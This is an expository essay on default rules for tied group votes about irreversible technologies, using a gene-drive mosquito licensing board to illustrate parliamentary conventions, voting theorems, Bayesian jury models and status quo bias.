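# Default rules for deadlocked group decisions about irreversible technological risks

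## What happens when a vote is tied?

Committees, courts, parliaments and treaty bodies all need a rule for tied votes. For most decisions the rule matters little, because the group can vote again next month. It matters much more when the group is deciding whether to permit a technology that could do great harm and that nobody could withdraw afterwards, such as a self-spreading genetic change in a wild species or mining on the deep seabed. Groups choosing a rule can draw on social choice theory, which is the mathematics of turning many people's votes into one group choice, and decision theory, which deals with choosing well when the consequences are uncertain. They can also draw on the record of real deadlocks, some of which stopped a project and some of which let it through.

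Suppose a government lets an eight-member board license the release of mosquitoes carrying a gene drive. A gene drive is an engineered genetic change that a parent passes to nearly all of its offspring instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population from a few released insects. The applicants want to suppress a species that carries malaria. Four members vote for release and four vote against.

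The board is in *deadlock* because no option has the support that the rules require. An even split is the simplest case, but a board that needed six votes to act would also be deadlocked at 5–3. The *status quo* is the state of affairs before the vote, and it need not be safe. Here, wild mosquitoes do not carry the drive, and people catch malaria from them. The *default* is the outcome that takes effect if the group reaches no decision. An *irreversible step* is an action that nobody can undo, or can undo only by accepting losses close to the harm itself. The release would very likely be one, since the board could not recall the insects once the drive had spread, and a second drive designed to overwrite the first would be another release with its own risks.

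People often confuse the default with the status quo because the two coincide in many systems. If the law forbids any release without a licence, a 4–4 vote keeps the mosquitoes in the laboratory. If the law instead lets an application take effect after ninety days unless the board objects, the same vote results in their release, even though the board has decided nothing in either case.

### What existing bodies do

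The most common convention is that a tied motion fails. The US House of Representatives adopted it in 1789, and the wording in its manual, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, is "In case of a tie vote, a question shall be lost." The reason is that a motion proposes an action, and the group takes that action only if more members want it than do not. Lords of the Blog's *Different ways of doing things* (2014) gives that explanation for the British House of Lords, which had split 245–245 that afternoon over a lobbying bill.

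The rule requires someone to define what counts as failing. The House of Lords used to rely on a Latin maxim, *semper praesumitur pro negante*, roughly "the presumption is always for the negative". In 1951 a committee recommended replacing the maxim because it was obscure and members had read it in different ways, according to its report in Hansard (1951), the official record of debates. The replacement is now Standing Order 55, set out in the House of Lords' *Equality of votes* (2025). Under it, a bill or a piece of secondary legislation can be rejected or amended only if a majority votes to do so. On other matters, a proposal fails unless a majority supports it. Lord Faulkner of Worcester applied the order from the chair in October 2025 when he declared a tied amendment lost, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill Debate* (2025).

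The order therefore protects the text in front of the House, even where that text would change the law. If ministers laid regulations permitting the mosquito release, and the Lords split evenly on a motion to reject them, the regulations would stand, so a rule that sounds like "when in doubt, do nothing" would let the release go ahead.

The House of Commons hands a tie to a person. Its Speaker, who presides and otherwise does not vote, has a casting vote when the two sides are equal, but does not use it freely. By a convention known as Speaker Denison's rule, after a nineteenth-century holder of the office, the Speaker follows principles that the House of Commons Information Office's *Divisions* (2010) sets out:

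- where further discussion is possible, vote for it;
- where it is not, let no decision pass without a majority;
- on an amendment to a bill, leave the bill in its existing form.

On 3 April 2019, the House of Commons tied 310–310 on Hilary Benn's amendment to give MPs another day of votes on alternative forms of Brexit (Rentoul, 2019, *The House of Commons is so divided on Brexit*). The Speaker, John Bercow, broke the tie by voting against it. He said that "important decisions should not be taken except by a majority" and that it was not for the chair to create a majority that did not otherwise exist (Parallel Parliament, 2019, *Business of the House Debate*). He added that he would probably have voted in favour at a bill's second reading, an early stage, because that would let the debate continue.

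Bercow's vote kept the House's existing timetable and had no effect on the timetable for leaving the EU. Oliver Letwin told MPs in the same debate that the underlying issue was whether Britain should leave the following week without a deal.

A chair who followed Denison's rule on the mosquito board would vote against release, because release ends the discussion, but would vote to send the application to a second round of review. The third principle can favour the less cautious option. If four members wanted to add a condition to the draft licence, such as a wider buffer zone around the release site, and four did not, the chair would vote to leave the draft unchanged. Denison's rule keeps the chair out of the argument, but whether it also helps contain the mosquitoes depends on which question the members have tied on.

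Appeal courts have a third convention. When the US Supreme Court divides equally, the lower court's judgment stands. That happened on 22 May 2025 in *Oklahoma Statewide Charter School Board v. Drummond*, a case about whether Oklahoma could have a publicly funded religious charter school. Justice Amy Coney Barrett took no part, and the other eight justices split 4–4. Oklahoma's supreme court had blocked the school, as the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court deadlocked on Oklahoma Catholic charter school funding case* explains, so the school stayed blocked. The opinion consists of one sentence affirming the judgment "by an equally divided Court" and a note that Barrett took no part.

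The US Supreme Court explained the reasoning behind this practice in *Durant v. Essex Company* in December 1868. Durant had lost a property claim and appealed, and the judges split evenly. He then sued again, arguing that a divided court had decided nothing. Justice Stephen Field answered that a court cannot take "affirmative action" when its judges are equally divided. The party who appeals is asking the court to act by reversing the judgment, which requires a majority. The earlier judgment therefore binds the parties as firmly as if the judges had all agreed, although the tie sets no precedent for other cases.

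Field's opinion also shows that the result of a tie can depend on which order is in place when the judges split. In one old English case, *Chapman v. Lamphire*, a plaintiff had won a verdict and the defendant moved to stop the judgment. The judges split two against two, so the motion failed and the plaintiff got his money. In another, *Iveson v. Moore*, the plaintiff had also won a verdict, but the court had already made a provisional order halting judgment, and the motion was to lift that order. The judges again split equally, so the order stayed in force and the plaintiff lost. The court remarked that he could have entered judgment if the judges had split one motion earlier. Whoever sets the agenda therefore has some power over the result.

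Pidot, in *Tie Votes in the Supreme Court*, examined all 164 ties between 1925 and 2015 and found that the disputed issue either came back to the court fairly soon or turned out not to matter much. This is reassuring about courts because they can hear an issue again, but it carries over poorly to the mosquito board, where a second vote would come too late if a release had already gone ahead by default.

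### May's theorem and the even-number problem

Each of these conventions favours either the text under discussion, the chair's principles or the lower court. The natural candidate for a rule without such a bias is simple majority voting, and the classic argument for it is a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952.

Count a vote for release as +1 and a vote against as −1. The sum is the *margin*, votes for minus votes against. A voting rule takes the eight votes and returns +1 (release), −1 (refuse) or 0 (a tie). May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, imposed four conditions on such a rule, which Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, restate in plain terms:

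- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes, and a tie counts as a result.
- It treats all voters alike, so that only the number of votes on each side matters and not who cast them. This is *anonymity*.
- It treats all options alike, so that if every member switched sides the result would switch too. This is *neutrality*.
- It responds to votes in the right direction. A member who moves towards release never pushes the result towards refusal, and if the group is tied, one member changing from refusal to release is enough to make release win. May called this *positive responsiveness*.

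Simple majority voting is the only rule that satisfies all four. For the board of eight, anonymity means that the result depends only on the margin. Neutrality means that reversing the margin reverses the result, so a margin of −2 gives the opposite result to +2. A margin of 0 must therefore give a result that is its own opposite, and only a tie fits. Responsiveness means that if one member then switches to release, release wins, and further switches to release cannot undo the win. Release therefore wins at every positive margin and, by neutrality, loses at every negative one, which is majority rule.

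May's theorem is a strong argument for majority voting, but it doesn't resolve a 4–4 vote because it allows a tie as a result. A board voting on a licence to release mosquitoes can record a tie in its minutes, but the release will still either happen or not.

If the rule must also always pick a winner, it cannot satisfy both anonymity and neutrality when the number of voters is even. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) states this for two voters and two options, and the same argument covers every even number. Suppose board members A to D vote for release, E to H vote against, and the rule picks refusal. If all eight switch sides, every vote for release becomes a vote for refusal and vice versa, so by neutrality the winner must change to release. But there are still four votes on each side and only the names have moved, so by anonymity the winner must still be refusal. The same contradiction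 follows if the rule initially picks release.

This is hard to dismiss because, as *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2022) notes, scholars widely regard the two conditions as "minimal demands". Ties are rare in a chamber of several hundred, but not on a small board. Eight members who each vote yes or no can do so in 256 ways, and 70 of those are even splits.

Appointing nine members prevents ties on a yes-or-no question as long as all nine vote, but the Oklahoma case shows how one recusal can make a tie possible again. With three or more options, nine members can tie even if everyone votes. Hervé Moulin proved the general condition in 1983, and *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (2026) summarises it. With n voters ranking m options, an anonymous and neutral rule that always picks a single winner exists only if n shares no factor, other than 1, with m!, the product of all whole numbers from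 1 to m. For two options that product is 2, so n must be odd. For three options, such as release, refuse and run a caged trial first, the product is 6, so a board of seven works but a board of nine fails, because 9 and 6 are both divisible by 3. Nine members can split into three camps of three, each ranking the options in a rotated order, and the swapping argument applies again.

### Favouring an option, favouring a voter, drawing lots

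A board that must have a winner therefore has to drop neutrality and favour an option, drop anonymity and favour a voter, or choose at random. Bubboloni and Gori (2017), in *Breaking ties in collective decision making*, treat a tie-breaking rule as a refinement of the original voting rule, one that picks a single result from among those the original left tied. An eight-member board can thus keep majority rule for every split from 5–3 upwards and make one of these compromises only at 4–4.

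The Lords and the Supreme Court resolve ties by favouring one option. This takes little effort, and every member knows before voting what a tie will bring. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the favoured option. Goodin and List call the preference for a default arbitrary unless there is an independent justification for it, and a custom about how to word motions hardly provides one.

Favouring a voter usually means giving the chair a casting vote. If the chair is one of the board's eight members, this means a second vote in a tie. The chair's choice then settles the result in 70 of the 128 ways the other seven members can vote, compared with 30 for an ordinary member. This gives the chair more than twice the influence of a colleague, and when a licence is contested, the applicants and their opponents will both know to fight over the chair's appointment.

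Denison's rule is meant to keep the casting vote but remove the power that comes with it. A Speaker who always votes as the precedents direct no longer exercises judgment, so in effect the House has gone back to favouring an option. Only habit enforces the rule. The Parliament of Australia's *The Speaker's vote* lists 39 casting votes in that country's House of Representatives, and most of the recent ones cite the British principles, but some early ones departed from them. In May 1914 Speaker Johnson used his casting vote to carry the Government Preference Prohibition Bill at its introduction, first reading, second reading and third reading. The third-reading vote broke Denison's rule, because there was no further debate in the House for him to keep open. The bill tied on all four votes and passed the House only because he voted for it. A mosquito board that relies on convention to restrain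 its chair runs the risk that the chair will settle a tied vote the same way.

Drawing lots favours neither a voter nor an option. If the board tosses a fair coin at 4–4, each option has a one-half chance, and swapping the two camps doesn't change those chances. The contradiction disappears because members have equal influence and the options have equal odds, which are all that can be divided equally in a tie. The wording of the motion also stops mattering, since "shall we release?" and "shall we refuse?" lead to the same coin toss, so the trick that decided *Iveson v. Moore* would not work. British returning officers draw lots between tied candidates for this sort of reason, and few people think the loser has been wronged.

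Two tied candidates, however, have equal claims to a seat, and choosing the wrong one is about as bad either way. The board could make two very different mistakes. It could release a drive that turns out to be harmful, or refuse one that would have saved lives. Let *p* be the probability that release does serious harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *B* the benefit lost by a mistaken refusal. Releasing on a tie has an expected loss of *pH*, and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. Tossing a coin has the average of the two, so it can never beat the better fixed choice, and it equals that choice only when the two losses match. With *p* at one half, *H* at 100 and *B* at 10, the expected loss is 5 for refusal, 50 for release and 27.5 for the coin. If the values of *H* and *B* are reversed, release has the lowest expected loss, at 5, and the coin's is still 27.5.

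A defender of drawing lots can reasonably reply that the members have already weighed the harm, each in their own way, and that they disagree about *p*, *H* and *B*. Four of them presumably think that *pH* is the smaller number. Using one camp's figures to break the tie would count that camp's opinion twice.

The reply works against anyone who claims to know the figures. It is less effective against the fact that one of the two outcomes is permanent, which both camps could accept while disagreeing about everything else. Suppose the applicants come back every year and the board splits 4–4 every time. They can try again a year after losing a toss, but they need to win only once because release is permanent. After *k* tied votes, the chance that the mosquitoes have been released is 1 − (1/2)^*k*, which is one half after the first vote and fifteen sixteenths after the fourth. Each toss is fair,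 but a series of them heavily favours release. To keep the odds even, the board would have to refuse ever to hear the application again after a losing toss.

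## What does an even split say about the danger?

Tossing a coin at 4–4 makes sense only if the board knows nothing that favours one option. Whether the tie itself favours one depends on what the members disagree about. Four may think the gene drive is dangerous while four think it is safe, or all eight may agree about the danger but disagree about how much risk is worth taking to prevent malaria.

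In *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) give an example of a split purely over facts. A panel of doctors is deciding whether a patient should have a risky operation. The doctors agree on how good a success would be and how bad a failure would be, they have the same attitude to risk, and they have all examined the patient. Some still expect the operation to succeed, while others expect it to fail. Each doctor's opinion is evidence about the outcome, so counting the opinions could be informative.

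A board can also split evenly over values, and the minutes would show the same result. Suppose all eight members put the chance of serious harm at 3%, which means odds of safety of about 32 to 1. If four would release the mosquitoes at any odds better than 20 to 1 and four insist on 100 to 1, the vote is 4–4. If one of the stricter members lowered her standard to 30 to 1, the vote would become 5–3 for release. The extra vote would not be evidence that the mosquitoes are safe, because all eight members would still put the chance of serious harm at 3%.

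List (2003), in *What is special about the proportion?*, uses this distinction to explain how a group can justify its voting rule. If a question has an independently correct answer, the group can ask which rule finds it most often; otherwise it has to defend its rule on other grounds, such as the protection of minorities. Many public decisions involve both kinds of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) suggests that the real problem in politics is often an ambiguous question, and "should we release?" is an example. The board would do better to ask its members separately whether the evidence points to safety and what odds of safety would justify a release. The calculation that follows applies only to answers to the first question.

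### Votes as evidence

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out in 1785 how much a group can learn from its members' votes. His *jury model* assumes that there are two possible states of the world, which here are that the drive is safe or that it is dangerous. Each member votes according to their own reading of the evidence and is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half and is the same in both states. (From here on, *p* is a member's accuracy, not the chance of harm as in the discussion of coin tosses.) The model also assumes that the members' errors are independent, so that given the true state, one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

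Take *p* = 0.7. If the drive is safe, a member votes for release with probability 0.7, and if it is dangerous, with probability 0.3. A vote for release is therefore 7/3 times as likely in the safe case, and by Bayes' theorem it multiplies the odds of safety by 7/3. A vote against multiplies them by 3/7. Each vote against cancels one vote for, and what remains is the margin:

posterior odds of safety = prior odds of safety × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^margin

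The prior odds are the odds before anyone votes, which the board might estimate from the record of similar projects. A 10% chance of danger means prior odds of 9 to 1 against danger. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives the formula and points out that Condorcet's version left out the prior, in effect assuming even odds.

When the vote is tied, the margin is zero, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds don't change. A board of eight with this accuracy splits 4–4 about 13.6% of the time when the drive is safe and exactly as often when it is dangerous, so the split doesn't help the board tell which it is. The board has to base its decision on the prior odds and the stakes alone.

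Suppose a safe release brings a gain of 1 and a dangerous one a loss of 20, compared with not releasing. For release to have a positive expected value, the board needs odds of safety above 20 to 1. If the loss is 100, it needs odds above 100 to 1.

| Vote (for–against) | Odds of safety if the prior chance of danger is 10% | Odds of safety if the prior chance of danger is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | 1.7 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
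| 4–4 | 9 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 5–3 | 49 to 1 | 539 to 1 |
| 6–2 | 267 to 1 | 2,935 to 1 |

With a 10% prior and a loss of 20, the board should hold on a 4–4 vote and release on a 5–3 vote. With the same prior and a loss of 100, it should release only if the vote is at least 6–2. With a 1% prior and a loss of 20, a 4–4 vote favours release, and a 3–5 vote narrowly favours holding.

A 4–4 tie can support either refusal or release, depending on two numbers that the board had, or should have had, before the vote. Those numbers can also provide the independent justification that Goodin and List ask of any default.

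A group can sometimes avoid favouring either side by choosing a middle outcome. Goodin and List imagine a drug with mild benefits and mild side effects. The state licenses the drug if it is 90% sure that the drug works, bans it if 90% sure that it does more harm than good, and otherwise lets shops sell it without official endorsement. A gene drive has no obvious middle outcome, since a small release can spread as far as a large one.

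A tie leaves the odds at 9 to 1 whatever the members' accuracy, *p*. If members are right only 55% of the time, a 5–3 vote raises the odds to about 13 to 1, and the board should still hold. The prior matters even at a tie. Someone who thought danger and safety equally likely at the start would need a 6–2 vote to accept a loss of 20, and members who disagree about the prior can reach opposite conclusions from the same tie without an arithmetic mistake.

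### When members miss one kind of error more often

Opposing votes cancel out only if members are equally good at recognising safe and dangerous projects, which is a strong assumption. A dangerous gene drive may look just like a safe one for years. Suppose members approve safe projects 90% of the time but reject dangerous ones only 60% of the time. A vote for release is then weak evidence of safety, because members also approve 40% of dangerous projects. It multiplies the odds that the project is safe by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. A vote against release is strong evidence of danger, because members reject only 10% of safe projects. It divides those odds by 0.6/0.1, or 6.

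One vote on each side therefore multiplies the odds of safety by 2.25/6, or 0.375, and four on each side multiply them by 0.375^4, or about 0.02. Prior odds of 9 to 1 in favour of safety fall to 0.18 to 1, so the chance of danger rises from 10% to about 85%. This board would tie on about 23% of dangerous projects but on less than 0.5% of safe ones. Because its members seldom object, four objections are alarming even when four colleagues disagree.

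If the two rates are swapped, an even split becomes evidence of safety. When members approve only 60% of safe projects but object to 90% of dangerous ones, objections are common and approvals are hard to get. Four approvals and four objections then multiply the odds of safety by about 51, from 9 to 1 to about 455 to 1. Those odds are high enough to justify release even with a loss of 100.

A board that wants to interpret its own ties needs to know which way its members tend to err, which is hard to learn from experience. Harm may eventually reveal that the board was wrong to approve a dangerous project, but nobody finds out when it rejects a safe one. The board could test members on old cases whose outcomes are known, though these may be a poor guide to a new technology.

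### Shared sources, unequal expertise and abstention

Independence is the least realistic of Condorcet's assumptions. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other's votes, but the *Jury Theorems* article explains why their errors can still be correlated. Members read the same studies, trained in the same methods and heard the same witnesses, so whatever misled one of them has probably misled others.

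Suppose three of the five supporters in a 5–3 vote rely entirely on the same computer model of how the drive will spread. If the model is wrong, all three are wrong, so they should count as one voter. The vote is then effectively 3–3, the odds of safety fall from 49 to 1 to 9 to 1, and the board should hold after all. A 4–4 vote can hide an imbalance in the same way. If all four supporters rely on the applicants' field trial while the four opponents have separate sources, the vote is effectively 1–4. The odds of safety are then about 0.7 to 1, so the chance of danger is near 58%.

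Adding members doesn't solve this problem. If everyone depends on the same evidence, even a very large group does no better than the evidence allows, and it goes wrong when the evidence is misleading. When members share their sources in debate, each becomes better informed, but their votes become more alike and so count for less as separate pieces of evidence.

Members also differ in skill. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, prove that the best rule for independent voters of unequal accuracy gives each a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the voter's probability of being right. This weight is the logarithm of the factor by which the vote changes the odds. An ecologist who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and a colleague who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. If a board of one such ecologist and seven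 such colleagues splits 4–4, the ecologist's side should carry much more weight. With a 10% prior probability of danger, the odds of safety are 54 to 1 if the ecologist supports release and 1.5 to 1 if the ecologist opposes it.

It is hard to know who deserves the extra weight. Members will dispute each other's accuracy figures, and an applicant who can influence the weights can influence the decision. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich note that if a group chooses its rule before it knows who its members will be, the rule will probably give everyone an equal vote. *An application of simple majority rule to a group* (2023) also offers a justification for simple majority voting in an even-numbered committee when the members' abilities are not common knowledge. But with equal votes, the board may treat a 4–4 split as uninformative about the danger when it does contain information.

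Abstentions can break or create a tie, and their meaning depends on the reason. If the eighth member stays out because she owns shares in the applicant, her absence isn't evidence about whether the mosquitoes are dangerous. A 4–3 vote among the others has a margin of 1, so the odds of safety are 21 to 1, and release just passes the threshold of 20. But suppose she has no conflict of interest and abstains three times as often on dangerous projects as on safe ones, because she dislikes voting against colleagues. Her abstention then divides the odds by three, to 7 to 1, and the board should hold. Counting her abstention as half a vote for each side would wrongly leave the odds at 21 to 1.

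### The margin, the proportion and the quota

In Condorcet's model, the strength of the evidence from a vote depends on the margin, regardless of the size of the group. A fixed share of the votes, such as the two thirds that many bodies require to guard against mistakes, is therefore the wrong measure. A 10–2 vote is exactly as strong as a 504–496 vote, since both have a margin of 8. List (2004) gives an even less intuitive example, in which a 507–493 vote is better evidence than a unanimous vote of twelve because its margin is 14 rather than 12.

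With a 10% prior, a loss of 100 and *p* = 0.7, a margin of 3 is enough. That is 6–3 on a board of nine, or two thirds, but 51–48 in an assembly of 99, or less than 52%, so a two-thirds rule would suit the board but be far too strict for the assembly. List also proves that if members' accuracy is lower than the required share, the chance of approving a safe project falls towards zero as the group grows. If members are right 60% of the time, a large assembly under a two-thirds rule would refuse almost every project, whether safe or dangerous.

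There are sound reasons to doubt that a 504–496 vote is as strong evidence as a 10–2 vote. One is that nobody knows *p* exactly. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson treat every level of accuracy as equally likely at first, then update on the vote. They find that the size of the group then matters as well as the margin. A 10–2 vote suggests that members are good at judging the question, while 504–496 is close to what a thousand coin tosses would produce. Tied votes still cancel when *p* is unknown, because they cancel at every value of *p*.

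Unequal error rates also mean that votes with the same margin can provide different evidence. Suppose each member approves 90% of safe projects and catches 60% of dangerous ones. A 2–0 vote for approval raises the odds that a project is safe from 9 to 1 to about 46 to 1. A 5–3 vote has the same margin but lowers the odds to 2.4 to 1, because members rarely object to safe projects, and so each objection lowers the odds more than an approval raises them.

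None of this justifies using a fixed proportion to measure evidence. List finds that with equally accurate, independent voters, the proportion is the right measure only if each voter's accuracy *p* falls with group size *n* so that *p*/(1 − *p*) equals e^(*k*/*n*) for some constant *k*. Unanimity then multiplies the odds by e^*k* whether the group has five members or five hundred, as if a fixed amount of evidence were divided among the members. Members of large groups may well put in less effort, but there is no reason to expect their accuracy to fall along that exact curve. A group can still keep a two-thirds threshold for another reason, such as giving minorities some protection.

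Economists have turned the same reasoning into formulas for the best quota. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, derive the best special majority from three things: the initial bias towards the status quo, the members' ability and the size of the group. Their general theorem adds the stakes. For equally accurate members, it makes release the better choice when

margin > ln(threshold odds/prior odds) / ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

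For the mosquito board with a loss of 20, the right-hand side is 0.94, so a margin of 2, the smallest winning margin possible on an even-numbered board, is enough. With a loss of 100, it is 2.84, so the board needs a margin of 4, which is a 6–2 vote.

The general theorem also implies that the prior and the stakes can together outweigh everything the members could add. Nitzan and Paroush conclude that in that case the decision-maker should not consult the members at all. Eight unanimous votes from members who are each right 70% of the time multiply the odds by about 880, from 9 to 1 to roughly 7,900 to 1. If the loss were 10,000 times the gain, the board should refuse even at 8–0. A tie would then make no difference, and only better evidence or more accurate judges could justify going ahead.

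Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) generalised these results in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations*, and Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich restate the rule for members whose accuracy differs between safe and dangerous cases. With the original 10% prior and loss of 20, the board that often misses danger should require a 6–2 vote for release instead of 5–3. The board that objects too readily should release even when the vote is 3–5 against. Few real bodies would accept a rule that lets three votes override five, and anyone proposing one would need to be very sure about the error rates.

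### Asking for probabilities as well as votes

A member who is 51% sure that the drive is safe and a member who is 99% sure may cast the same vote. Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014) therefore suggest in *When Is Voting Optimal?* that members with a common goal should report probabilities instead. Dividing each member's odds of safety by the prior odds shows how much that member's own evidence changed the odds. If the evidence is independent, the board multiplies the prior odds by all of these factors and compares the result with the threshold.

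The same 4–4 split can call for release or for holding, depending on how likely each board member thinks the danger is. Suppose the prior chance of danger is 10%, the loss is 20 and the four supporters each put the danger at 4%. If the four opponents each put it at 12%, only slightly above the prior, the pooled odds of safety are about 200 to 1 and the board should release. If the opponents each put it at 40%, the pooled chance of danger is about 74% and the board should hold.

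On the board with the milder opponents, no member puts the danger below 4%, yet the pooled figure is about 0.5%. The pooled figure is correct if each supporter has found separate evidence of safety. If they have all read the same reassuring study, multiplying counts that study four times. A plain average of the eight estimates gives 8%, or odds of 11.5 to 1, and the board should hold. A board that asks its members for probabilities therefore has more reason to ask what evidence they are based on.

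Voting does as well as pooling probability estimates only under narrow conditions. Ben-Yashar and Danziger prove that even the best weighted vote can always match the pooled result only if each member's evidence comes in at most two strengths. Allowing abstentions raises that limit to three, and adding options such as "strongly for" and "weakly for" raises it further. They also compare six people who pool their estimates with seven who vote by simple majority. Each person has three independent clues of equal quality, and neither state is favoured. The six are always more likely to be right, but the gap can be small. If each clue is right two times in three, the six are right about 92.5% of the time and the seven about 92.1%.

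The gain can be much larger when the stakes are high, because members may vote according to the stakes rather than their evidence. With a 10% prior and *p* = 0.7, a member whose own evidence points to safety puts the odds of safety at 21 to 1. If the loss is 100, that member will sensibly vote against release, and so will everybody else. The vote will be 0–8 even if six of the eight members found evidence of safety. In that case, probability estimates would have shown that the combined evidence put the odds of safety at 267 to 1.

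Estimates are also easier to abuse than votes. Honest reporting is stable in Ben-Yashar and Danziger's model because all members want the same thing. A member who cares more than the others about malaria could understate the danger as 0.1%, which multiplies the odds of safety by 111, whereas a vote at 70% accuracy multiplies them by only 7/3. Deciding formally by vote and publishing the estimates alongside limits the effect of one dishonest estimate.

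Collecting both also helps the board find out why it is tied. If supporters and opponents give similar probabilities, they are probably split over values, and another safety study is unlikely to change many votes. If their probabilities are far apart, the members can compare their evidence and look for a test that would show which camp is mistaken.

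## Is the status quo the right default?

While the board's members compare their evidence, the application still needs a default outcome. The usual suggestion is to keep the status quo, since no majority wants to change it. This sounds cautious because it seems to offer four things: the present state continues, nobody has to act, the board can change its mind later, and nobody comes to harm. If the law forbids release without a licence, the mosquito board gets the first three by doing nothing, but people still come to harm from malaria, which killed an estimated 597,000 people in 2023 according to the World Health Organization's *World Malaria Report 2024*.

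### When the status quo, inaction and safety come apart

Imagine a second board, which runs malaria control on an island. Its crews spray insecticide under a contract that ends in December. The spraying keeps malaria rare, but the mosquitoes are slowly becoming resistant. This board could face four different choices:

- The *status quo* is spraying. To keep it, the board has to sign a new contract.
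- *Inaction* means that the contract lapses, the crews go home and malaria returns.
- The *reversible option* is to replace spraying with weekly releases of sterile male mosquitoes. They leave no offspring, so the board can stop whenever it likes. More spraying is harder to undo, because resistance may persist for years.
- The *safe option* is whichever choice has the lowest expected harm. If sterile males work badly on this island and a gene drive has done well in long trials elsewhere, that could be the drive.

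If keeping things as they are requires spending money, a deadlocked board's staff cannot do it unless someone has authorised the spending. A rule of "no change without a majority" doesn't settle whether they should renew an expiring contract or let it lapse.

The reversible option may also not be the safe one. In 1996 the World Health Organization's member states recommended destroying the last known stocks of smallpox virus in 1999, but they have postponed doing so ever since, and two laboratories, one in the US and one in Russia, still hold the virus. Keeping it is reversible, since governments could destroy it next year. Supporters of destruction think keeping it is more dangerous, because the virus could escape and nobody could reverse that.

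### Why people favour the present state

People tend to prefer an option merely because it is the existing one. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated this in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), with questionnaires given to 486 students. In one question, students imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose whether to invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students read that the inheritance was cash. Others read that much of it was already invested in one of the four options, and that moving it would cost almost nothing in tax and commission. An option generally attracted more support when it was already in place.

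Samuelson and Zeckhauser used an election to illustrate the size of status quo bias. Their results imply that if two candidates would split the vote 50–50 on neutral terms, an incumbent would win by 59% to 41%. An incumbent whom only 39% of voters would choose on neutral terms could still narrowly win.

An effect of that size would matter on a small board. Suppose each of eight members is equally likely to vote either way on a neutrally worded question. The chance of at least five votes for release is then 36%. If calling refusal "the status quo" lowers each member's chance of supporting release to 41%, that chance falls to 19%. This is only an illustration, since experts with months of evidence may be harder to sway than students filling in a form.

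The finding has mostly held up. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the original questions in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 Americans recruited online. They found strong support for the bias in questions about a public budget, an investment portfolio and college jobs, but not in one about the colour of a car.

Some of this preference may be sensible. A student could reasonably guess that the great-uncle had picked his investments for a reason. The mosquito board has less reason to prefer the status quo, because nobody picked the present number of mosquitoes.

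A preference for the status quo is also easy to confuse with a preference for not acting. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron's *Status-quo and omission biases* (1992) separated the two by using hypothetical cases in which things would change unless somebody acted. People still tended to prefer doing nothing. On the island, that tendency would favour letting the spraying contract lapse, even though this would end the status quo.

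### The reversal test

Researchers can detect status quo bias by comparing the choices of people with different starting points. For *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (1991), Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo surveyed two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a reliable supply and one with more power cuts. Both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they already had, and only 5.7% chose the other group's service with a 30% discount. Among those with more power cuts, 58.3% preferred their existing service, and only 5.8% would pay 30% more for the better one.

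A board has only one starting point, so its members have to imagine another. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) proposed a way of doing this in *The Reversal Test*, an article mainly about whether people should use medicine to raise human intelligence. Applied to the mosquito board, it goes as follows:

1. Name the quantity that the proposal would change. Here it is the number of malaria-carrying mosquitoes, which the applicants want to cut to a tenth of today's level.
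2. If a member thinks that this would do more harm than good, ask about a change in the opposite direction, such as ten times as many mosquitoes.
3. If the member thinks that this would be bad too, ask why the present number should be better than both a smaller and a larger one.
4. If the member has no answer, suspect status quo bias.

The number of mosquitoes today is a by-product of drainage, farming, bed nets and the weather, so it would be a coincidence if it were the best number. It still could be, perhaps because bats and fish depend on mosquitoes, so a large cut would do ecological damage, while an increase would spread more malaria. But the member can't defend it by appealing to evolution, which has adapted mosquitoes to survive and reproduce regardless of the harm to people.

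Most opponents would probably answer instead that fewer mosquitoes would be good, but that they object to using a gene drive to achieve this. The reversal test doesn't count against them, because it concerns the amount of something and not the method of changing it. It can still help the board, since members who object only to the method may support a different one.

Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* adds a natural change and then reverses it. Suppose a run of wet years is about to double the number of mosquitoes, and releasing the gene drive would halve it, keeping it at today's level. Some opponents might now accept release because it would preserve the present number. Then suppose the wet years end and, with the drive still in place, the number will fall to half of today's. Should the board remove the drive to bring the mosquitoes back?

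A member who would release the drive in the wet years and not remove it afterwards accepts a world with the drive and half as many mosquitoes. The applicants could bring about that world by releasing the drive today. Bostrom and Ord conclude that such answers create a strong presumption in favour of the original proposal.

The double test creates a conflict between two ideas of the status quo, keeping the present number of mosquitoes and leaving things alone. In the wet years, a member can keep the present number only by acting. When the rain stops, leaving things alone means accepting fewer mosquitoes. Someone who opposes release today out of attachment to the status quo has to decide which of the two they want to preserve.

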